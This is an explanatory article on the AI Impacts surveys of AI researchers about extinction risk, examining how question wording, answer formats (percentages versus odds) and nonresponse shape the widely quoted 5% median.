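# Framing Effects and Nonresponse Bias in Surveys of AI Researchers on Extinction Risk

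## What did the AI Impacts surveys ask, and whom?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks AI researchers how fast they expect AI to advance and how they expect it to affect humanity. Part of each questionnaire concerns extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or leave people alive but with no say over their own future. There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds, so people who want a number often rely on AI researchers' guesses. The best-known number from ESPAI is a median estimate of 5%.

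### The rounds and the people invited

Katja Grace has led every round. She and John Salvatier, also of AI Impacts, ran the 2016 one with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to the people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main conferences in machine learning. The results appeared in Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

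Most machine learning research is published at conferences, so a list of conference authors is an easy and transparent way to decide who counts as an AI researcher. The list is also broad. A doctoral student with one accepted paper gets the same invitation, and the same weight in the results, as the head of a large laboratory.

In the summer of 2022 Grace repeated the survey with a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, while another team surveyed the other half. In October 2023 her team expanded the survey to six venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the 2023 results as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, adding the 2022 round. A fourth round followed in 2024.

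| Round | Whose authors AI Impacts invited | People contacted | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 (a random half) | about 4,271 | 738 |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 |

Earlier surveys had asked researchers similar questions. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover", about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial. The closest forerunner of ESPAI is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), which surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek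 AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people surveyed, 170 responded. Its question about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence" has almost the same wording as ESPAI's and the same five outcomes, but its definition was less demanding, requiring only that a machine do most human professions as well as a typical person.

On average their respondents gave an 18% probability to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", but participants in the artificial general intelligence conferences gave 24% and the most-cited authors gave 8%. The conference participants also replied at a much higher rate (65% against 29%) and supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so the 18% average depends a good deal on who replied. AI Impacts avoided part of this problem by inviting authors from a fixed list of venues instead of hand-picked groups.

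### The 2023 questionnaire, from the email to the last page

A researcher who had a paper at ICLR in 2022, for example, would have received an email in early October 2023 announcing the survey. The invitation, with a private link, followed on October 15, and four reminders went out before the survey closed on October 24. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues deliberately kept it vague to limit how much strong opinions about AI risk affected people's decisions to take part. However, the emails also included some of the survey team's names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which could still have suggested an interest in risk.

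The email offered $50, or the same sum to charity, for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes. The team first made this offer to 1,003 people picked at random and invited another 1,003 without payment, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, and some people have wondered whether that shaped the results. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that such funding was easy to get, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

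The questionnaire opened with a welcome page. In the 2022 version, preserved in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents read that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and that they should give their "current best guesses". "Best guesses" is a fair description of the answers, because respondents had 15 minutes for a long list of topics and cannot have spent more than a minute or two thinking about the probability of extinction.

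The questionnaire varied between respondents from the welcome page on. At most stages, the software randomly picked one of several questions, or one of several versions of a question. This random assignment kept the questionnaire short and made it possible to compare versions. Because chance alone decided who saw which version, the groups should be alike in every other respect, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the version is the cause. A framing effect is a difference of this kind between versions that ask for the same thing, or nearly the same thing, in different words or formats. For example, on questions about when AI would reach some milestone, half the respondents were given a set of future years and asked for probabilities, while the other half were given probabilities and asked for a number of years.

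Random assignment also explains some small response counts that have misled readers. Only 655 people in 2023 answered the question about extinction within a hundred years. Nearly all the others had received a different version of the question rather than refusing to answer it.

Human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. By then, half the respondents had rated how much concern eleven other scenarios deserved, from deepfakes to a powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong. Everyone then reached the only mandatory question, which asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes to show how good or bad they expected the "overall impact of this to be on humanity, in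 the long run". The outcomes were "extremely good" (with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example), mostly good, roughly neutral, mostly bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Near the end of the survey, respondents got one of three versions of a question about extinction. About half got the general version and typed in the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter got the loss-of-control version, in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter got the 100-year version, which adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one. AI Impacts first used the 100-year version in 2023.

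All three questions cover more than extinction, so a researcher who expects people to survive under the permanent rule of machines should count that future too. Grace concedes in the *FAQ* that the answers do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and she sees some evidence that the share is low.

### What "median 5%" means

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is the ordinary average. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.4%. If the highest answer were 90% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would rise to 21.4%. A few very high answers therefore raise the mean above the median, and no very low answers can offset them because nobody can answer below 0%.

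On the five-outcome question in 2023, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Müller and Bostrom had also found a mean above the median when they asked about dates. Their respondents' median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because nobody could pick a year in the past and a few picked years in the very distant future.

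The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The extinction questions also had medians of 5%, except the one about loss of control, which had a median of 10%. A median of 5% means that half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or higher. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading it as the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe.

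### How the figure travelled

According to Grace, the paper on the 2016 round was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017. The 2022 round reached an even wider public through a *New York Times* essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. In it, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when "half the engineers who built it" see a 10% chance of a crash that kills everyone. They then wrote that half of more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had put the chance of human extinction, or similar disempowerment, at 10% or more.

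The essay's 10% matches the median for the loss-of-control version of the question, which 162 people answered that year. The general version, which is closer to the essay's wording, had a median of 5%. "Half" is close for the respondents, since 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" on the five-outcome question. The aeroplane comparison is weaker, because the respondents had published papers at two conferences and nothing about the sample ties them to the companies building the most advanced systems.

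Harris put it more bluntly in a talk, saying that "50 percent of AI researchers believe there's a 10 percent or greater chance" of extinction from our inability to control AI, as reported in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. He applies the figure to all AI researchers, though it comes only from those who answered one version of one question, and he leaves out the words about disempowerment.

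Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* covered the 2023 round and attributed to "leading AI scientists" a 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. It presented the median of very widely spread answers as a joint finding. It also tied the 5% to loss of control, but the question about loss of control was the only version with a median of 10%. The article called the respondents "leading", but the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

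Some citations are more careful. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the 48% as a share of respondents and quotes the right answer option. But it calls the surveyed authors "attendees" and gives the number surveyed as 738, the total for the whole survey, although 559 people answered that question.

### Two doubts

Even an accurately quoted figure might change if the question were asked differently. The loss-of-control version describes one route to disaster, so its probability can't logically exceed that of the general version, but its median was twice as high. A respondent who types "5" may also just be choosing a small round number, and might answer differently if asked for odds such as 1 in 10,000.

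The other doubt is about who replied. In 2023, 2,778 of the 18,459 people successfully invited responded, a response rate of 15%. Survey researchers distinguish item nonresponse, where someone takes the survey but skips a question, from unit nonresponse, where someone does not take the survey at all. Item nonresponse was rare in ESPAI. Unit nonresponse covers the other 15,681 people, including 492 who opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything.

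Nonresponse biases a survey's result only if the people who didn't answer differ, on the question asked, from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI's promises, declined Müller and Bostrom's survey, telling them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", because he considered all talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many unworried researchers declined the ESPAI invitation for the same reason, the 5% is too high.

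Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she ignored her invitation from AI Impacts because she generally does not answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. Nonresponse like hers distorts the median only if people who get a lot of email hold different views on extinction from people who don't. Mitchell suspects that people who get more email are more senior.

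## How much did the wording of the extinction question change the answer?

The effect of wording is easier to check than nonresponse bias, because each respondent saw a randomly chosen version of the extinction question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) wrote several versions partly to learn "how much difference wording makes". These are the results for 2022 and 2023.

| Version | Year | People who answered | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Answered 10% or more |
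|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 | under half |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 | half or more |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 | 51% |
| 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 | 41% |

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. Both are large. An interquartile range of 19 points with a median of 5% is consistent with quartiles of about 1% and 20%, so even the middle half of respondents gave answers that differed by up to a factor of about twenty.

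The percentages in the last column are for 2023. The 2022 medians give a rough idea of the equivalent shares. A median of 5% among 149 people means fewer than half answered 10% or more, and a median of 10% among 162 people means at least half did. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 shares as answers "greater than 10%" in one place and 10% or higher in another. Only "10% or higher" can be right, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%.

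### Why the answers don't add up

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 8% chance that people lose control of AI systems and this causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a 4% chance that AI causes one of those outcomes some other way, such as a terrorist using it to design a plague. She should answer 8% to the loss-of-control version of the question and 12% to the general version. Someone who thinks loss of control is the only route should give the same number to both, and nobody can consistently give the general version a lower number.

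If every respondent had answered both versions consistently, the median, the mean and the share of people above any threshold would be no higher for loss of control than for AI in general. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the versions at random, and in both years the group asked the narrower question, about loss of control, gave higher answers on every measure in the table.

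On its 2022 results page, AI Impacts called the loss-of-control event "necessarily less probable" than the general one and suggested that the higher answers could have come from noise or from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits one's mental picture. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) called the loss-of-control median "weirdly more" than the general one and suggested that this happened because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

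### Could it be chance?

The published figures are enough for a rough test. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, and it measures how much the mean would wobble from one random sample to the next. For 2023 the calculation runs as follows:

- General version: 23 / √1,321 = 0.63 points.
- Loss-of-control version: 26 / √661 = 1.01 points.
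- Difference between the two means: √(0.63² + 1.01²) = 1.19 points.

The observed difference was 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. If the two wordings had the same effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur in about 7 of every 1,000 surveys.

In 2022 the samples were much smaller. The difference was 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.74 (1.75 standard errors), and chance alone would produce a gap like that about 8 times in 100. Grace's guess about noise was reasonable at the time, but it is harder to defend now that a second round, with more than six times as many people answering these two versions, has found a difference in the same direction. Pooling the two rounds, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a difference of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors. The rounds may not be fully independent, since some researchers may have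 answered in both years, but the gap is very probably real.

The difference of 3.2 points is also small, about an eighth of the standard deviation, so you can predict very little about a person's answer from the version they saw.

A small shift in answers was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. Most people give round numbers, and few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share of respondents answering 10% or more passes half. In 2023, that share was 47% for the general version of the question and 51% for the loss-of-control version, a difference of about one respondent in twenty-five.

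Grace was right, then, that the median sat near a divide. But moving four people in a hundred from 5% to 10% raises the mean by only 0.2 points, and the mean rose by 3.2, so most of the rise must come from people who gave higher answers. The interquartile ranges support this. If the lower quartile is about 1% for both versions, the top quarter of answers starts at about 20% for the general version and about 30% for loss of control.

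### The five-outcome question

All respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence before they reached the extinction question. AI Impacts received 2,704 answers to the outcomes question in 2023.

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Mostly good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Mostly bad | 18% | 15% |
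| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100% because each person's answers do. The medians add up to only 75% because the median respondent is a different person for each outcome.

57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. Of the 68.3% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48.4% still put at least 5% on "extremely bad". Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 58.6% put at least 5% on "extremely good". Seniority made a modest difference. The share giving "extremely bad" at least 5% was 62.3% among people with a hundred or more citations and 48% among people with twenty or more years in their current field.

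This question had the same median as the general extinction question, 5%, but a much lower mean, 9% against 16.2%. One would expect its numbers to be higher. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, so they couldn't give a low answer just because they thought such machines were impossible. "Extremely bad" also includes disasters short of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The mean was even lower than the 14.4% for the 100-year version of the extinction question, although that version has a deadline and doesn't assume HLMI.

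The 7.2-point gap is more than twice the gap between the general and loss-of-control versions. Chance can't explain it, because the gap would be about nine standard errors even if the five-outcome answers varied as much as the general ones.

A respondent could still consistently give a lower number on the five-outcome question, because it covers only the effects of HLMI. AI short of HLMI might also destroy humanity, for example by helping someone make a virus, and that would count only under the general extinction question. But for this to reconcile the average answers, AI short of HLMI would have to account for at least 7 of the 16 points. That seems unlikely, since the usual arguments for extinction risk concern machines at least as capable as people.

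A better defence is that people differ in what they count as "extremely bad". Grace added the extinction questions in 2022 because she had found the phrase ambiguous after the 2016 survey. She worried that people might include disasters milder than extinction, which would raise the five-outcome answers. But the ambiguity could also lower them. Permanent rule by machines that look after people well counts as disempowerment, yet a respondent might call it neutral or even good in the five-outcome question. Someone who expects AI to bring a thousand wonderful years and then human extinction might do the same, because that question asks about the "overall impact" of HLMI "in the long run". The general extinction question has no time limit, so the same person should count the eventual extinction in full.

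The questions also differed in format. For the extinction question, respondents typed a single number into a blank. The five-outcome question, in the 2022 questionnaire that AI Impacts published, had five boxes that each started at 0, with a running total underneath. The outcomes ran from best to worst, with extinction last. A respondent who worked down the list and gave the first four outcomes a total of 95% had only 5% left for extinction, and one who left the last box untouched answered 0%.

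### What psychologists would expect

Psychologists know all of these patterns from other settings. The best known is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983 in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They told students about Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller because that description fit Linda better, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

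Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the AI Impacts survey, because each group saw only one version of the question and the version with a named cause drew the higher estimate. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than a thousand people. Another estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood on that scale. The typical estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from this effect. Tversky and Kahneman found a larger one at a forecasting congress, where most of the people they tested were professional analysts. The analysts gave a typical probability of 0.14% to a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.47%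 to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break.

Many films and most popular arguments about AI risk involve humans losing control of AI, so loss of control is an easy way to picture AI causing human extinction. Without that scenario, the phrase "future AI advances" is vague.

Tversky later worked out a more general account with Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994). On this account people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), meaning roughly how much evidence comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A against an alternative B is

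P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The important assumption is that a description gains support when someone "unpacks" it into its parts. If an event consists of parts 1 and 2, then

s(whole) ≤ s(part 1) + s(part 2).

In one study, people put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When people estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%. The list gave them no new information and only reminded them of what natural causes include.

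The same idea applies to both oddities in the AI survey. Respondents who read the general version have to think of ways AI might end humanity, while those who read the loss-of-control version are given one. Under the inequality, the judged probability of the whole can't exceed the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts, but a vividly described part can still be judged more likely than a vaguely described whole.

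The five-outcome question unpacks the alternative to extinction, rather than extinction itself. Suppose that extinction has a support of 1, and that "no extinction", without further detail, has a support of 5. The judged probability of extinction is then 1/6, or about 17%. If the questionnaire instead spells out four better futures with a combined support of 10, the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%. I chose these numbers to match the survey means, so they show only that the theory can produce such a gap.

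Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in a 2005 paper on how decision analysts elicit probabilities, found that the number of answer categories also affects the probabilities people give. People seem to start by giving every category an equal probability and then adjust too little. The starting point is 20% each with five categories, but 50% for a single question about extinction, which has two implied categories, yes and no. An unlikely event therefore gets a higher number in the yes-or-no format. Fox and Clemen found this bias even among leading experts in decision analysis, though it shrank as people knew more about the subject.

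The equal share influenced at most some people's answers in 2023. A model in which every answer blends the respondent's real belief with the equal share can fit the means of 9% and 16.2%, with an average real belief of about 5.5% and a weight of 24% on the equal share. But then nobody would have answered the general question with less than 12%, which is half of 24%, and more than half of the respondents did.

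The five-category format alone can't explain why the gap between the two versions grew to seven points, because the categories were the same in 2022, when the gap was less than two points (a mean of 14% for the five-outcome version and 15.7% for the general one). AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions between the rounds, which may have mattered.

A simpler possible explanation for the loss-of-control answers involves no bias. Some respondents may have taken "human inability to control" AI as given and estimated how likely extinction would be in that case. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that people lose control and a 50% chance that this would cause extinction should answer 20% × 50% = 10%, but would answer 50% under the conditional reading. A few such responses would raise the mean and stretch the top of the distribution, which is what happened.

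These explanations imply different corrections. If respondents misread the question or were swayed by a compelling story, the loss-of-control answers are too high and the general ones are the better guide. If the general version failed to remind people of a risk they take seriously, the general answers are too low. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

### Within a hundred years, or ever

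The 100-year version also narrows the general question, but here the answers moved slightly in the direction logic requires. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, a difference of 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The share of people answering 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors, so the deadline probably had some effect.

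Taken literally, the means imply that respondents place almost nine tenths of the risk within the next century. This view is coherent, because someone who expects HLMI within a few decades might think that whether humanity survives its arrival will be settled long before 2123.

Other explanations also fit. Respondents may have assumed a horizon of a few decades even when the question gave none, so the deadline told them nothing new. Or they may have given a number that expressed how seriously they take the risk, without thinking through the time involved. AI Impacts asked about only one deadline in 2023, but asking about several would help separate these explanations. If people gave nearly the same number for ten years as for a hundred, they probably weren't thinking about time.

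Naming a cause raised the answers, while naming a deadline lowered them a little. Both additions make the event narrower, but a cause also gives the respondent something to picture, which may explain the higher answers.

### "Mostly consistent"

Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three extinction questions as "mostly consistent", with medians of 5% or 10%. In its FAQ, AI Impacts calls the finding of a median of at least 5% "robust across question variants".

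The survey gives good evidence that the typical respondent saw more than a negligible risk, whichever wording they were given. The median was at least 5% for all four questions. It was 5% for respondents in industry, in academia, and among those who had studied in North America or Europe, and 10% for those who had studied in Asia. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about them.

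This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Each respondent answered the five-outcome question and one extinction question, so part of the agreement comes from the same people giving similar answers twice. All four questions called for percentages, so the agreement can't show what people would have said in odds. Medians can also match when the answers differ, if many people choose the same round number. The five-outcome question and the general version share a median of 5%, but 38% of people answered 10% or more to one and 47% to the other, and the means differ by a factor of 1.8.

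The loss-of-control result also undermines an argument in the FAQ. Grace reasons that if the median respondent gives 5% for the next hundred years, the median for all time must be at least 5%, because a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one it includes. By the same reasoning, a median of 10% for loss of control means that the median for AI in general must be at least 10%. But 1,321 people answered the general question, and their median was 5%. The 5% floor holds only because respondents to the general question gave that median directly.

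A similar problem affects what Grace and colleagues infer about the phrase "extremely bad". They suggest that most of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" was for extinction or something equally permanent, because the answers to the extinction questions were close to the five-outcome answers. AI Impacts had made the same guess after the 2022 round. The inference works only if respondents treated extinction as one part of "extremely bad". But their average answer for extinction was higher than their average answer for "extremely bad", so the two numbers can't be compared in that way.

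How much the wording matters depends on how the answers are used. Most respondents gave at least 5% on the five-outcome question, and at least half did on each extinction question. Half gave at least 10% on the loss-of-control version, but not on the other three. The mean is more sensitive to wording, ranging from 9% to 19.4%. An economist would multiply the mean by the size of the loss to get an expected cost, so the choice of question alone would more than double the result.

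No one has directly tested the psychological explanations on AI researchers. The obvious experiment is to show the same researchers the general and loss-of-control questions side by side and let them revise their answers. If they lowered their loss-of-control estimate, it was probably inflated. If they raised their general estimate, they had probably overlooked something when they first gave it.

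## Do people give smaller numbers when they answer in odds?

All the ESPAI extinction questions ask for a percentage. Percentages suit events such as rain or an election win, but a researcher who thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity would have to type 0.0001. If such researchers type a small round number instead, the percentage format is partly responsible for the median of 5%.

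The main evidence that people give smaller numbers when they answer in odds comes from an experiment on college graduates, not AI researchers. Their median estimate fell by a factor of more than half a million when the question changed.

### The experiment

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it as a side project of their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated and debated the chances of various disasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

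For comparison, the researchers asked similar questions of 912 college graduates recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. The graduates answered in percentages, and their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

FRI then asked the same group a new version of the question. The graduates first saw about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

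| Who answered, and how | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" after the examples | 1 in 15 million (0.0000067%) | 1 in 30 million (0.0000033%) |

The graduates' median was 750,000 times lower in odds than in percentages for extinction from any cause, and 600,000 times lower for extinction caused by AI. But the ratio between the two risks changed little, with the AI median at two fifths of the total in percentages and half of it in odds. The graduates seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how dangerous AI is compared with everything else, but very little sense of how likely extinction is.

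The questions also differed from ESPAI's in content. They had a deadline of 2100 and covered only extinction (the tournament set the threshold at a world population of 5,000), while ESPAI also counts permanent disempowerment.

### Two changes at once

The new version changed the answer format, added the examples, and was asked second. Hearing the same question again, after a list of very long odds, may have suggested to people that their earlier answers were too high.

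Separating the effect of the format from the effect of the examples would take four randomly assigned groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, odds without examples, and odds with examples. FRI compared only the first and last of these. The list of examples could have used percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%, but nobody knows how the graduates would have answered.

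Later work has varied the list of events but not the format. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said his team gave members of the public a new list without the rarest events, and several people chose the lowest number left. He thought these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to convey that they think the risk is very low. Either way, the number they wrote depended on where the list stopped.

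Older surveys also suggest that showing people small numbers affects their answers, even without the "1 in X" format. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to run several surveys about human extinction within 50 years. Respondents chose from eighteen options, six of them below 1%. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, his medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. The lowest and highest medians came from samples of more than 200 people each who had read identical wording.

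The medians from two runs of the same question can easily differ by a factor of 100,000 if about half the people choose an option near zero and the other half choose 1% or more. A few extra people on one side then move the median across the gap. The means stayed between 11% and 18% in all of Greenberg's surveys because they depend mostly on people who give high answers.

FRI's medians may hide a similar split. A median of 1 in 30 million means that at least half of the graduates gave that answer or a lower one. The others could still have answered 2% or 20%.

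### Where the numbers might come from

Most people answer percentage questions in whole numbers, which leaves only 0 and 1 for a very unlikely event. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a study by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked 395 Americans in July 2018 to type in the chance of human extinction. For the next 100 years, 20% wrote 0 and 12% wrote 1, but only 4% wrote anything in between. A reader of the study suggested that someone who agrees with a one-in-a-million estimate might still enter 1%, because it "feels like it's basically the bottom of the scale".

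People can use decimals when they want to, though. Answering in percentages, the AI experts in FRI's tournament gave AI-caused extinction a median of 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100. The graduates' median for 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Since the graduates gave such a small percentage for 2030, their 2% for 2100 looks a little more deliberate.

The "1 in X" format has the opposite bias, toward low probabilities. Adding a zero takes one keystroke and makes the probability ten times smaller, and there is no lowest answer. High probabilities are awkward to write, since someone who thinks the chance is 70% has to put "1 in 1.4".

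The same probability can also feel different in the two formats. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who thinks a risk is small may therefore be comfortable answering "0.1%" but find "1 in 1,000" alarming and give longer odds. This is a guess, because the research is about how people read numbers chosen by others, not how they choose their own.

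Some respondents may use a percentage loosely, much as they would use a word. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, Khan said she was optimistic and then, in Karger's paraphrase, put it at "maybe like 15%", though most people would call a 15% chance of dying this year terrifying.

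Others may write 50% to mean that they have no idea. If a tenth of respondents had done this and AI Impacts left them out, ESPAI's median across the three extinction questions would still be 5%, because AI Impacts reports that the answer at the 45th percentile is also 5%. The mean for the general version would drop from 16.2% to (16.2 − 5) / 0.9 = 12.4%. A list that starts with a coin toss at 1 in 2 might discourage this use of 50% by reminding people that 50% is a definite claim.

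People's answers can also shift towards the reference numbers they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A list of odds that runs from a coin toss to a baby becoming president makes one in a million look like an ordinary answer. A box that asks for a number from 0 to 100 also anchors answers, towards the percentages people know from weather forecasts and elections.

People also don't seem to have a stable view of tiny probabilities that a neutral question could uncover. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. Asking may have raised the first answers, and the examples may then have pushed answers too low.

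Examples don't always push estimates down. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The right answer was about 1 in 50,000. This is one person answering one question, but it shows how a comparison can help when the true rate is known.

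Surveys that ask the public for percentages also disagree with one another. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. FRI's graduates gave 2% for the same event and date.

### Grace's reply

In the FAQ, Katja Grace says she thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much for ESPAI. One of her arguments is that 5% is a strange thing to write if you mean 0.0001%. Someone who feels they should enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, and changing those answers to tiny fractions would not change the median.

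The 2018 survey supports her, since many people wrote 0 or 1. FRI's results on extinction from any cause are harder to reconcile with her argument. Half of the graduates ended at 1 in 15 million or lower. Suppose their first answers were spread like those in the 2018 survey, which had the same median of 5% over a similar period. Only 36% of the 2018 respondents wrote 1% or less, so at least 14% of the graduates would have gone from more than 1% to less than one in ten million. Some people who write 3% or 5% do seem willing to accept a tiny number afterwards. The medians don't show whether they meant it all along or changed their minds because of the list.

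If an answer of 5% really means less than 1%, Grace also asks whether 10% means less than 2%, and what 50% would mean. She would find it odd if many researchers truly believed the risk was above 10% while hardly any believed it was near 5%.

This argument can be checked against the 2023 figures. On the general version, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more and 53% answered less. The median would fall to one in a million only if nearly all of that 53% meant one in a million. If just four in every hundred respondents wrote 5% and meant it, 51% would really mean 5% or more, and the median would still be 5%. On the loss-of-control version, 51% answered 10% or more, so the median would stay at 10% whatever the others meant. The median would be easiest to lower on the 100-year version, where 41% answered 10% or more and about one respondent in ten would have to mean 5% to keep it at 5%.

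The 5% median is therefore reliable as long as the people who wrote 10% or more meant roughly that. Grace assumes they did, but Khan's 15% is a reason to be less sure. Grace finds it odd that many answers are near zero, many are high and few are in between, but the public's answers seem to follow the same pattern. At least one of Greenberg's samples had a median of 0.00001% and a mean of 11% or more.

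Rounding affects the mean even less than the median. Even if everyone who answered below 10% on the general version meant exactly zero, the mean would fall by less than 5.3 points, from 16.2% to about 11%. It could come close to one in a million only if the people who wrote 20%, 50% and 90% were wrong as well. So rounding matters less for estimates of expected harm, which depend on the mean, than for headlines that quote the median.

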